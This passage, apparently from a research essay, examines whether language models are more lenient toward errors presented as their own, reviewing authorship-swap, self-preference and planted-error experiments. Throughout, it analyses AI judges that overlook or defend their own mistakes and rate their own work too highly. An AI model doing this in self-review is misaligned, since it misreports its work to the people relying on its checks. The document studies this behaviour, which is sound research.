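# Do language models go easier on their own errors? Authorship-swap experiments as a test of motivated commitment

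## The question, its terms and its human precedent

An authorship swap is an experiment that presents the same text to a language model as its own work and as someone else's, then compares the model's judgments. Researchers use this design because language models often accept errors in their own output that they would reject in someone else's. The self-versus-other asymmetry is the difference in how often a model flags an error under the two presentations. Researchers disagree about whether it reflects a disposition to protect positions the model has adopted or a cause that involves no motive, such as the format of the message or uncertainty about the answer.

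*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) illustrates the asymmetry with the sum 1 + 1. Tsui asked a chat model for the answer and began the model's reply with a statement that the answer is 3. The model ended its turn without correcting the error. When Tsui instead put the same statement in the user's message, after the question, the model objected, gave the answer as 2 and briefly explained addition. Ignorance of arithmetic cannot explain the difference, and Tsui found a similar gap, wide on average, across 14 open models.

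In a person, the same behaviour would suggest an unwillingness to take back a claim, but Tsui, not the model, wrote the false sentence.

### Chat roles and text the model did not write

A language model processes a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a page in the manual of a widely used software library, all language models continue a sequence of tokens, including those not trained for chat. Chat training is further training on text formatted as messages. The software converts a list of messages, each with a role and some content, into a single sequence with markers between the parts. The chat role is the tag that marks a message as coming from the user, the assistant (the model itself), a tool or the system, which supplies standing instructions. Before the model replies, the software usually adds a marker that opens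 an assistant message. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The tag that marks text as the model's own is part of the input, so whoever assembles the input can set it. Foreign text is commonly put under the assistant's tag in two ways. The first is prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the beginning of the assistant's message and the model continues from the last word. Developers mostly use this for harmless purposes, such as setting the format of an answer. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for requests to its Claude models, describes the method. The second is to insert a complete assistant message earlier in the conversation and follow it with a new user message. This works because the service does not carry the conversation over between requests, so the caller sends the whole history each time. Anthropic states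 that the earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude.

A planted error is one that an experimenter inserts in either way, and a model's own error is one that it generated. The actual author is whoever produced the text, and the presented author is whoever the prompt names or implies. In Tsui's example, the presented author changed between the two runs but the actual author did not.

The model's task depends on how the text is planted. After a prefill, the model is in the middle of a message, nobody has asked it to check anything, and stopping is a normal way to finish. If the planted text is a complete turn, the model begins a new message, usually in reply to a question. Hugging Face notes that prefilling the answer of a reasoning model, which usually writes out its working first, closes the space for that working before the model generates anything.

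Commercial services have also narrowed what outsiders can test. Tsui worked mainly with open models because most closed ones do not accept a prefill. On Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, a prefill produces an error, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. The model also attaches a signature to each block of its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *preserved thinking*, the service by default rejects a request that returns one of these blocks after an earlier turn has been changed. This currently applies to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. An experimenter can still change the turn by removing the reasoning that followed it, but the model then receives the altered text without the reasoning that originally accompanied it.

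### Detecting, locating and correcting

A model that leaves its own error in place may have failed at any of three tasks, which Li (2026) defined separately in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. Detection is judging whether a given solution to a problem is right. Location is naming the first wrong step in a wrong solution. Correction is producing a new solution whose final answer matches the reference answer.

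Li had three models solve 500 of the more complex word problems in a grade-school set, then returned each of the 346 wrong solutions to the model that had written it.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Flagged as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with the model's own hint about the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
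| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo identified four in five of its wrong solutions as wrong and corrected about a quarter. Claude 3 Haiku identified one in ten of its own but corrected slightly more than GPT-3.5-Turbo did. The likeliest explanation for Haiku's result, which Li offers, is that a model told to check its work may solve the problem again and reach the right answer without identifying a mistake. A model can therefore detect an error without correcting it, or correct one without detecting it.

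Li's detection prompt asked whether "this solution" to a math problem was correct, without saying who had written it, while the correction prompt referred to "your previous solution". Claude 3 Haiku's 10% came from the detection prompt, and the model did better under the correction prompt, which named it as the author. The comparison is not an authorship swap, because the correction prompt also told the model to check every step and fix what it found. A reader who saw only that Claude 3 Haiku missed 133 errors could easily have attributed this to loyalty to its own work, even though nothing in the detection prompt had told the model that the work was its own.

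The detection figures have a second gap. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%. Such a score mixes sensitivity, which is how well a judge separates wrong steps from right ones, with threshold, which is how much evidence it requires before calling a step wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have had higher sensitivity or just a lower threshold, and the test would have needed correct solutions as well as wrong ones to distinguish the two.

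Li also proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, ones of interpretation or logic, which models seldom correct on review. The evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of the three models, corrected 5 of its 30 errors, and the models themselves sorted the errors into types. With hints about where the errors were, DeepSeek-Chat corrected 8, which contradicts Li's summary that such hints hurt every model. The other two models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, were already old when the study appeared.

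More recent models also often change an answer without getting it right. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in debate, where three copies of a model see one another's answers over several rounds, and in self-review, where a single model reviews its own answer. The study counted an error as detected whenever the answer changed. In debate, the rate of change ranged from 1.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems to 20.97% for GPT-4.1 on competition problems. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge that a changed answer is only a loose sign of detection, because answers can also change through chance variation or a difference in formatting.

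Locating an error is a separate difficulty. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that in one set-up, which treated the reasoning as continuous text, models placed the error later than stronger reference models did in 58.3% of cases. If a model marks the error too late and restarts from that point, it keeps the real mistake. When the reasoning was divided into separate steps, 60–80% of the retained parts were free of error.

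### Motivated commitment and capability limits

A capability limit is an inability to find or fix an error, no matter who is said to have made it. Motivated commitment is a disposition to protect a position because one has adopted it, and so to scrutinise less carefully where scrutiny would threaten that position. A model does not show motivated commitment if it defends an answer because the evidence favours it, or if it defends every claim in the conversation regardless of source. General carelessness does not count either, because it lets errors through whether or not catching them would threaten the model's position.

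Better models should miss fewer of their own errors if the cause is limited ability, but not necessarily if the cause is motivated commitment. Such commitment would be an aim that shapes the reasoning, and a more capable model could use its extra ability to find better arguments for the conclusion it already had. This matters wherever developers have a model check its own work. A checker with limited ability misses hard errors, but a committed one would miss errors it could have found, especially where admitting an error meant giving up its answer.

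Tsui asks whether a model cannot correct an error or does not. If a model can correct an error but does not, that does not prove commitment, because the failure may have causes other than motive. The model may have learned from its training texts that a message, once begun, continues smoothly to its end. It may be influenced by self-recognition, the ability to tell its own text from other text, or by familiarity, meaning how probable a text is under the judging model. Models that judge competing answers also show self-preference, a tendency to favour their own outputs beyond what the quality warrants, which may or may not involve a position the model has taken.

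### People judging their own arguments in disguise

Psychologists had run an authorship swap on people a decade earlier. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked whether people hold their own arguments to a lower standard than other people's. A person's own arguments and a stranger's usually differ in quality as well as authorship, so the researchers had participants judge arguments of their own while believing that someone else had written them.

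In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five short logic problems online, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer next to an answer and argument described as another participant's. They could keep their answer or change it. On the fourth problem, the experimenters switched the two, so participants saw an answer they had not given presented as their own, and their real answer and argument presented as the other person's. The answer presented as their own was the valid one if they had first answered wrongly, and the most common wrong one if they had answered correctly.

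Afterwards the experimenters described the trick and asked who had noticed it. About half (53%) said they had, although only about a third of those could say which problem it was. The main analysis covers the other 47%, who had missed the switch. Of these, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when it supported an invalid answer (66%) than when it supported the valid one (41%).

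In a second experiment, with 174 participants, Trouche and colleagues added an initial stage in which people gave a quick, intuitive answer before writing any argument. The researchers could then see whether people changed their answers while writing. Among the 54% who later missed the switch, about a fifth changed their answer on the critical problem at this point, and they did so about as often when the first answer was valid (24%) as when it was invalid (20%). When these participants later took their own argument for a stranger's, 58% rejected it, and they rejected invalid answers more often (69%) than valid ones (43%).

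The overall rejection rates are the weaker part of this result. Nearly everyone chose between two answers on the switched problem, so a participant who picked at random would have rejected their own argument half the time, and the observed rates of 56% and 58% are not far above that. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine article with the same title as the paper, offers the sceptical reading that some of those who missed the switch were paying little attention to the problems or to their own answers. The people who noticed the switch, whom the main analysis left out, had tended to do better at the logic. Random choice would not produce the difference between valid and invalid arguments, which was similar in both experiments. But that difference is also weak evidence in one respect, because a participant who had first answered wrongly now saw the valid answer presented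 as their own, and could prefer it without finding any flaw in the argument against it.

The switch also changed two things at once. It told participants that the argument was not theirs and that they had given a different answer, so the argument now opposed their supposed position. Trouche and colleagues' prediction concerned arguments that people both attribute to someone else and disagree with, and they compare their result to earlier findings that people examine an argument less closely when they accept its conclusion. On that account, agreement or disagreement could explain the result without any effect of authorship. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report a later test consistent with this, in which participants who received equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources did not seem to evaluate them differently. But the sources were all other people, so the test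 leaves open whether one's own name on an argument makes a difference.

Trouche and colleagues can explain the laziness without assuming a motive to protect one's position. They suggest that in conversation it often makes sense to open with an argument that took little effort, because the other person will point out its weaknesses and one can then improve it. A listener has more reason to be strict, since accepting a bad argument means accepting a false belief. With a language model, an experimenter can vary the two factors separately, and can keep the answer and the argument word for word the same while changing only the author identified in the prompt.

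## What each explanation predicts in a swap experiment

Even without a motive, several mechanisms could lead a model to judge its own work differently from others' work, but their other predictions differ. An experimenter can tell many of them apart by varying both the actual and the presented author, and by having the model judge sound work as well as faulty work.

### The rival explanations

If a model misses an error because it lacks the ability to detect it, changing the stated author should have no effect. A capability limit therefore cannot explain why a model catches an error when it is attributed to one author and misses the same error when it is attributed to the other.

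A shared blind spot arises when the cause of an error also keeps the model from noticing it on review. A model that misreads "twice as many as" while solving a problem will probably misread it again while checking the solution. Such a model may be good at checking other authors' work and still miss its own errors, even if the prompt doesn't identify who made them. Tsui relied mainly on planted errors for a related reason. A model that misses its own error even when it appears in a user's message may lack the knowledge to catch it.

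The model may also be unsure. Models tend to make errors on problems that are hard for them, and their verdicts on those problems are often close to guesses. Uncertainty favours neither author, but a weak cue such as a label can then determine the verdict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Roytburg and colleagues attributed almost 90% of observed self-preference to uncertainty. Repeating the question helps to distinguish uncertainty from a blind spot, because an uncertain model's verdicts will vary, while a model with a blind spot will keep missing the error.

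Familiarity and self-recognition both depend on the text itself. A model assigns high probability to its own phrasing, and if it rates probable text more highly, it will favour its own work without identifying the author. In self-recognition, the model does identify itself as the author, but that alone does not explain why it would judge the text more leniently. Commitment could explain the leniency, but so could a learned association between the model's own style and correct answers.

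Chat training may instead give a model the habit of responding to text from other roles but not to text in its own turn. In the training examples, the assistant responds to a user's message and seldom stops to correct itself. Tsui found that the typical example in several common training sets contains none of the words that usually introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on".

Continuation consistency has an older source in ordinary writing. Authors are likely to keep agreeing with what they have just asserted, so a system that predicts text will tend to do the same. Tsui cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that after a model states something false, its next words often fit the falsehood. This tendency should not depend on chat roles. If an experimenter asks a model to continue a letter by a fictional accountant who has just made an arithmetic error, continuation consistency predicts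 that the model will leave the error uncorrected, even though the accountant's position is not its own.

Unlike all of these, motivated commitment favors a particular conclusion. The psychologist Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, which lead people to use the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate, from directional goals, which lead them to use those most likely to yield the conclusion they want. A committed model would have the directional goal of keeping the answer it has adopted.

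### Actual author against presented author

A full swap experiment has four conditions. The experimenter takes some texts that the model wrote and some that it did not, and presents each once as the model's own work and once as another's. The four rates at which the model flags errors yield three quantities. The main effect of the presented author is the average change in flagging when the presentation changes. The main effect of the actual author is the average difference between texts the model wrote and texts it did not. The interaction measures how far the effect of presentation depends on who really wrote the text:

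interaction = (own text as another's − own text as own) − (other text as another's − other text as own)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model flags 30% of errors in its own text when the text is labeled "yours" and 60% when it is labeled "another's". For text by other authors, the rates are 50% and 60%. The "yours" label then lowers the rate by 30 points for the model's own text and by 10 points for other text. The main effect of the presented author is the average of these drops, 20 points, and the interaction is their difference, also 20 points. Averaged over both labels, the rate is 10 points lower for the model's own text than for other text.

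| Explanation | Effect of presented author | Effect of actual author | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | None | Only if one author's errors are harder to find | None |
| Shared blind spot | None | Model misses more of its own errors | None |
| Judge uncertainty | On hard items, if a cue tips the verdict | Model misses more of its own errors | Possible, because its own errors fall on hard items |
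| Familiarity | Little or none | Model is easier on its own text | None |
| Self-recognition | None, if the model goes by the text alone | Model is easier on its own text | Likely, if it believes a label only when the text fits |
| Habit of not answering its own turn | Yes for chat role, no for a label in words | None | None |
| Continuation consistency | Yes, when the same speaker continues | None | None |
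| Motivated commitment | Yes, if believing itself the author is enough | None, if believing itself the author is enough | Yes, if it must have reached the position itself |

Motivated commitment doesn't predict a distinct result in a swap experiment. It predicts the same result as a trained habit if the model becomes committed to whatever the prompt calls its work, and the same result as self-recognition if the model becomes committed only to answers it worked out itself. The experiment can rule out some explanations, but choosing among the rest requires further evidence.

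Chae and colleagues ran all four conditions with ten models, using material that removed differences in style. Each model picked 20 items from a shared pool of 200 one-sentence story elements, and the models then scored these selections from 1 to 7. For each judge, the researchers paired a selection it had made with one by another model that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. They then labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The self-label raised the average score by 0.43 points. The actual author made a difference of 0.02 points, and the interaction between label and author was −0.01. Neither was distinguishable from zero.

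The result for the actual author follows largely from the matching, and Chae and colleagues treat it as a check that the matching worked, so it cannot show that judges are indifferent to who produced unmatched work. The absence of an interaction is more informative, but they suggest that the selections may not have been distinctive enough for a judge to recognise its own. Story elements also have no errors to find, so the experiment measured changes in ratings, and its results may not carry over to missed mistakes.

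Chae and colleagues also argue that familiarity cannot explain the effect of the label, since the material was identical under both labels. This argument is weaker for experiments that move text between chat roles. The probability a model gives a text depends on everything before it, including the role marker, so moving the text can change how familiar it is to the model.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) did find an interaction in code review. Models rated patches (proposed changes to a program) that appeared either in a user's message in a fresh context or in an earlier assistant turn. The researchers paired several raters with several authors, and ratings differed most between the two placements when the rater had written the patch itself. They conclude that a harsher prompt in the fresh context does not alone explain the result, because it should have lowered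 the ratings of every author's patches.

The same reasoning suggests that neither a trained habit nor continuation consistency is the whole explanation, since both depend on where the text appears rather than who wrote it. It does not distinguish commitment from self-recognition. The interaction also does not hold in every setting. Khullar and colleagues found that in scenarios where an assistant operates a computer, ratings shifted even though the rater had not generated the action.

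### Why sound steps are needed as controls

Li's detection test, which used only wrong solutions, could not tell sensitivity from threshold. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for decisions under uncertainty, separates the two by also counting false alarms, the sound steps that a judge flags. It assumes that the evidence of error is higher on average for wrong steps than for sound ones, but that the two distributions overlap. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas for the two quantities involved:

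d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the proportion of wrong steps that the judge flags, and F is the proportion of sound steps it flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the means of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is 0 when the judge has no bias for or against flagging and positive when it is biased against flagging.

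The figures in this example are invented:

| Presentation | Wrong steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yours" | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| "Another's" | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Under "yours", z(0.4) is −0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The sensitivity is their difference, 1.03, and the threshold is half their sum with the sign reversed, 0.77. Under "another's", the values are 0.25 and −0.52, so the sensitivity is 0.78 and the threshold is 0.14.

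The model flags more steps of every kind under "another's", so it catches more errors, but it is worse at telling wrong steps from sound ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong. Under "yours" the model catches 40 errors and wrongly flags 90 sound steps. Under "another's" it catches 60 errors and wrongly flags 270 sound steps, so the 20 extra catches come with 180 extra false alarms. An experimenter who tested only wrong steps would report that the model examined its own work less carefully, even though it was better at telling wrong steps from sound ones in that work. Overall accuracy would not reveal the difference either if the test had equal numbers of wrong and sound steps, because at these rates it would be 65% under both presentations.

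We can't tell from the two detection rates alone how the model's sensitivity differs between the labels. In the example, the model catches 40% of errors under "yours" and 60% under "another's", with 10% false alarms under "yours". If the false-alarm rate under "another's" were also 10%, the model would discriminate better there, with a sensitivity of 1.53. At about 22%, the two sensitivities would be equal, and at 30% the model would discriminate better under "yours".

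Even with the controls, measured sensitivity is independent of the threshold only if the evidence is normally distributed for both wrong and sound steps, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect and note that yes-or-no verdicts cannot test it. In the invented example, a judge of fixed ability that moved its threshold would produce both rows of the table if the spread were about 1.5 times as large for wrong steps as for sound ones.

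Graded ratings avoid much of this difficulty. A researcher can use them to compute the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms at every threshold. For code patches, this area is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one. Khullar and colleagues report an area of 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. General leniency would have raised all the ratings without changing their order. GPT-5's ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, so it became worse at distinguishing them.

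False alarms can also change a lot while the detection of errors stays nearly the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. The models could always see the evidence of any violation, but the recommendations varied in how much detail they gave about how they had been checked. The models caught 99.3% of the bad recommendations when there was no such account and 100% when it was most detailed. Over the same range, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%, a change that a test using only bad recommendations would have missed.

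Training can also shift a threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, mainly moved the threshold and changed sensitivity very little. A model could therefore acquire a higher threshold for its own turn without being motivated to defend the turn's content.

### Signs that would favour commitment

Motivated commitment predicts that the gap grows with how much choice the model had over its answer and how much work it put into defending that answer. A model that picked an answer and argued for it at length should defend it more than a model that was given the same answer. But models pick answers they already find likely, which could also produce this difference. Khullar and colleagues partly controlled for this in multiple-choice tests. The model rated every option, chose one and rated them all again. The researchers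 then compared the rise in rating for its real choice with the rise for other options that the prompt presented as chosen. An equal rise for all of them would point to anchoring, a pull towards whatever option the prompt singles out. A larger rise for the real choice fits commitment, but it also fits a model that used the same evidence for both ratings. A cleaner test would use choices between options that the model first rated equally.

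If a model is committed to its conclusion, the gap should also be larger for errors that threaten that conclusion, such as a wrong sum that changes the final answer, than for slips in side remarks. A model that is lenient toward its own work in general should overlook both kinds. Errors that change the answer may be easier to notice, but the swap can allow for this by comparing the same errors under both presentations. A sharper test would use a mistake that weakens the model's case. A committed model should not overlook such a mistake, because correcting it would strengthen the conclusion.

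Finally, the gap should persist across formats as long as the model can tell that the position is its own. It should appear both when the text is in an assistant turn and when a user quotes it and correctly says that the model wrote it. If the gap came from a trained habit tied to the role marker, it would disappear in the second case. A committed model should show no gap in a fresh context that doesn't mention the author, because it would have no record of having adopted the position and so no commitment to protect.

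Other mechanisms can also produce some of these signs. Under continuation consistency, for example, investment would also widen the gap, because a long argument gives a text predictor more to be consistent with. The case for commitment would be much stronger if one experiment showed all three signs and the accountant's letter did not.

### From a gap to a motive

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) examined political bias experiments that attribute identical information to a friendly or an unfriendly political source. They argue that changing the source also changes other things that affect reasoning, so a difference in judgment need not come from motive. The same objection applies to an authorship swap, because a model can also take "you wrote this" as evidence of how reliable the text is.

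Different expectations about error rates could explain the thresholds in the invented example. A judge trying to be right as often as possible should flag a step when an error is more likely than not. The example's thresholds would be optimal for this goal if the judge expected 31% of the steps under "yours" to be wrong and 47% of those under "another's". Those expectations might be mistaken, but a model could form them from its training without any motivation to reach a particular conclusion. They would not explain a difference in sensitivity.

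Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar ambiguity in perception. People need a stronger stimulus to report a swear word than to report a neutral one. One interpretation is that the mind protects itself by perceiving the swear word less well. But people also find it embarrassing to report a swear word wrongly and do not expect one in an experiment, so they may perceive it equally well and wait until they are sure. Measuring sensitivity separately from the reporting threshold can distinguish these explanations. This measurement is less decisive for commitment, because a committed judge might search less carefully, which lowers sensitivity, or demand stronger proof before giving up the answer, which raises the threshold.

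In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) removed expectations from the comparison. Participants gave their median belief about a political fact, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the number was too high or too low and judged whether the source was truthful. Both messages were equally likely by the participants' own account, so neither should have affected trust in the source. Yet trust followed political preference on subjects including immigration, crime and climate change. An experimenter could ask a model for such a median after it had argued for a position, then test whether it put more trust in the message that helped its case. The test would work only if the model's stated median matched its real expectations.

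A motive could be present even if the swap shows no gap. The errors may have been so obvious that the model caught all of them, or so obscure that it caught none. The model may not be committed to a planted error because it never adopted the claim. Two biases may also cancel out, for instance if a model protects its own answers but is equally reluctant to contradict a user. And a model that is committed to a conclusion, whoever argues for it, would be equally lenient whether the error was presented as its own or as someone else's, so there would be no gap.

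### Whether "motivated" can describe what a model does

On a functional reading, a motive is whatever plays the role of a motive in behaviour, with or without feelings. Kunda's account fits this reading because it describes goals by their influence on which beliefs and strategies people use. Khullar and colleagues take a similar approach when they write that prior generation "acts as a commitment that biases subsequent judgment", although they consider the models they tested very unlikely to be scheming.

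The best argument for describing the model as protecting its answer is that this description can predict behaviour that a list of habits cannot. A model might defend its answer by overlooking a faulty step, then reinterpret the question when the experimenter points to the step, then dispute the standard of proof when the experimenter settles the interpretation. A habit tied to one format would not carry over from one defence to the next. Someone who thought the model was protecting its answer would expect another defence and would not rely on the model to check that answer.

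The best argument against motivated commitment is that a good predictor of human writing would show the same behavior without it. People defend their claims flexibly, and a model trained on their writing can continue that pattern for any speaker. It might defend an accountant's error as ingeniously as its own. The way the model continues a speaker's text would then explain the behavior, without assuming that the model had adopted a position. A person who retracts a claim may also lose face or money, whereas a model has no obvious stake in an answer beyond the conversation.

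A defender of the functional reading can reply that training may have rewarded confident, consistent answers and so given the assistant something like a stake in them. The defender can add that a self-review fails just as badly if the model is only continuing a stubborn character. These are good reasons for caution about self-review, but they do not establish motivated commitment. To show that, the model would have to defend its own answers more than it defends equally supported answers from other speakers whose words it continues.

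## Planted errors moved between the model's turn and someone else's

An authorship swap with planted errors varies only the presented author, so it covers two of the four conditions in a full design and cannot show whether the effect of presented authorship depends on who actually wrote the error. But the experimenter knows where the error is, can keep it identical under both presentations, and can choose problems the model can solve. Tsui moved whole wrong answers and solutions between the assistant's message and the user's. A later study copied a single false claim from an agent's notes into messages from other sources.

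### The same wrong answer in two messages

Tsui used three sets of items. The easiest pairs wrong answers with 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A or which of two numbers is larger. The next has 1,313 grade-school word problems with worked solutions. GPT-4.1 put one mistake into each solution (a misreading, a bad plan or a slip in execution), and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked that the mistake led to a wrong answer. The last has 448 harder mathematics problems with solutions containing natural errors by a language model. The tested models did not make these errors, so for them the errors are planted too.

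Each model saw every item twice, with the wrong text at the start of its own message in one condition and after the question in the user's message in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the model had reached the correct final answer. Tsui summarises the comparison as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's message ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

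Suppose a model reaches the right answer on 80 of 100 items when the error is in the user's message, and on 20 of the same 100 when the error is in its own. The blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. It is zero if it makes no difference whose message contains the error, and negative if the model does better with errors in its own message. If a model never recovers from errors in the user's message, Tsui sets the value to zero, because there is no evidence that the model could have fixed them. This measured gap is different from the shared blind spot described earlier.

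The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not write out reasoning before answering. Tsui also tested two closed models that accepted a prefill at the time, and their blind spots averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In the table, the blind spots for the open models are calculated from their average accuracies, so they differ slightly from the average of the individual blind spots.

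| Model | Items | Accuracy, error in user's message | Accuracy, error in own message | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 open models | Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 45% |
| 14 open models | Word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79% |
| 14 open models | Harder problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trivial questions | 82.2% | 69.2% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word problems | 88.4% | 32.8% | 63% |
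| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Harder problems | 38.2% | 8.0% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial questions | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Word problems | 97.4% | 65.5% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Harder problems | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34% |

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be larger where the gap in accuracy is smaller. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy differed between the two messages by 56 points on the word problems and by 30 points on the harder ones, where its blind spot was larger.

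Difficulty does not explain the pattern either. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from errors in its own message more often on the harder word problems than on the trivial questions, perhaps because a one-sentence answer leaves nothing more to write.

Tsui calls the gap consistent across model families and sizes. That is fair for the word problems, where no open model recovered from more than 58% of the errors in its own message. On the trivial questions, recovery rates differed widely between models. Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of such errors, and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%.

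The gap also appeared outside mathematics. On puzzles about logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8%. Qwen3-14B solved 99.6% of the tracking puzzles when the error was in the user's message and 9.6% when it was in its own. The length limit did not cause the gap either. When Tsui quadrupled it on the harder problems, most results barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 77.5% to 93.8% with errors in the user's message, but only from 47.5% to 50.9% with errors in its own.

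A capability limit cannot explain these differences, but a model can reach the right answer without finding the error. It would get full credit if it skipped the user's faulty solution and solved the problem from scratch, which is easier to do in a new reply than in the middle of a message that already contains the wrong working.

The two conditions therefore differ in more than the presented author. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate role from position in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role. The result is also what we would expect if models tend to stay consistent with the text they are continuing, or if training has taught them not to answer their own turns. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, and models trained to reason at length showed little gap even without it.

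### The lower bound for a model's own errors

Tsui also tested models on their own errors, taken from two public collections of model outputs. The blind spot formula isn't useful here because the test includes only errors the model left uncorrected. Accuracy with the error in the model's own message is zero by construction, so the blind spot would be 100% if the model fixed even one error in a user's message. Tsui therefore reports only the percentage of its own errors each model fixed when they appeared in a user's message. The main figures, for three small models, range from 4.3% to 10.8%.

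These figures are a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. A model that fixed an error under the user's name had that knowledge, but it may also have had the knowledge to fix some of the errors it missed in that condition. The samples are also small. The 4.3% is about six of 138 errors, with a margin of 3.4 points either way.

The figures do not measure the effect of the role, because a model that gets a second attempt at a problem will sometimes succeed after failing the first, whoever the prompt names as the author. To isolate the role, Tsui would have had to give the models the same second attempt with the error still in their own turn.

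Comparing the models' own errors with planted ones is more informative. Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer on 89.5% of the word problems when a user's message contained a planted error, but on only 6.4% of the problems from one of the collections when the message contained an error the model had made itself. That collection includes competition problems, and the figure is 12.5% without the two hardest sources. The two sets are not matched, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Most errors made by a model of this size probably reflect a capability limit or a shared blind spot, which moving the error to a user's turn would not remove.

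The 64.5% figure therefore applies to errors that models can mostly fix. Tsui also warns that it is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in practice.

### A false claim copied out of an agent's notes

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied agents, models that work through a task over several turns and keep their intermediate reasoning in marked thought blocks. For each task, they inserted a thought block with a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the agent's own reasoning and let the agent continue for two turns. They kept only the tasks on which the agent did not correct the claim.

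The researchers then told the agent to audit its reasoning, explicitly identify any intermediate result that looked wrong, and correct it before answering. In the baseline condition, they added nothing else. In three others, they placed a copy of the false claim before the instruction, either as a user message, as a calculator tool's response, or in a block labelled "memory" inside a system message. In a fourth, they used the user message again but put "Wait" before the claim. A software check confirmed that every copy matched the original byte for byte. The original stayed in the thought block, so the agent saw the claim twice in every condition except the baseline.

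Qwen2.5-72B, which was also one of the agents, judged whether each response explicitly identified the claim as wrong. Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and task type, with 30 tasks in each. The table gives the baseline rate of explicit correction and the change in percentage points under the three main labels.

| Model and task type | Baseline | User message | Calculator | Memory block |
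|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | +26.7 | +26.7 | +53.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0% | +60.0 | +3.3 | +86.7 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | +50.0 | +46.7 | +43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | +40.0 | +36.7 | +40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, arithmetic | 66.7% | +6.7 | 0.0 | +23.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, arithmetic | 30.0% | +66.7 | Not available | +66.7 |
| Phi-4-14B, arithmetic | 20.0% | +73.3 | +73.3 | +80.0 |
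| Qwen3-30B, arithmetic | 53.3% | −3.3 | 0.0 | +30.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7% | +16.7 | +3.3 | +16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0.0% | +80.0 | +56.7 | +63.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0% | +93.3 | +26.7 | +76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 66.7% | +6.7 | +16.7 | +13.3 |

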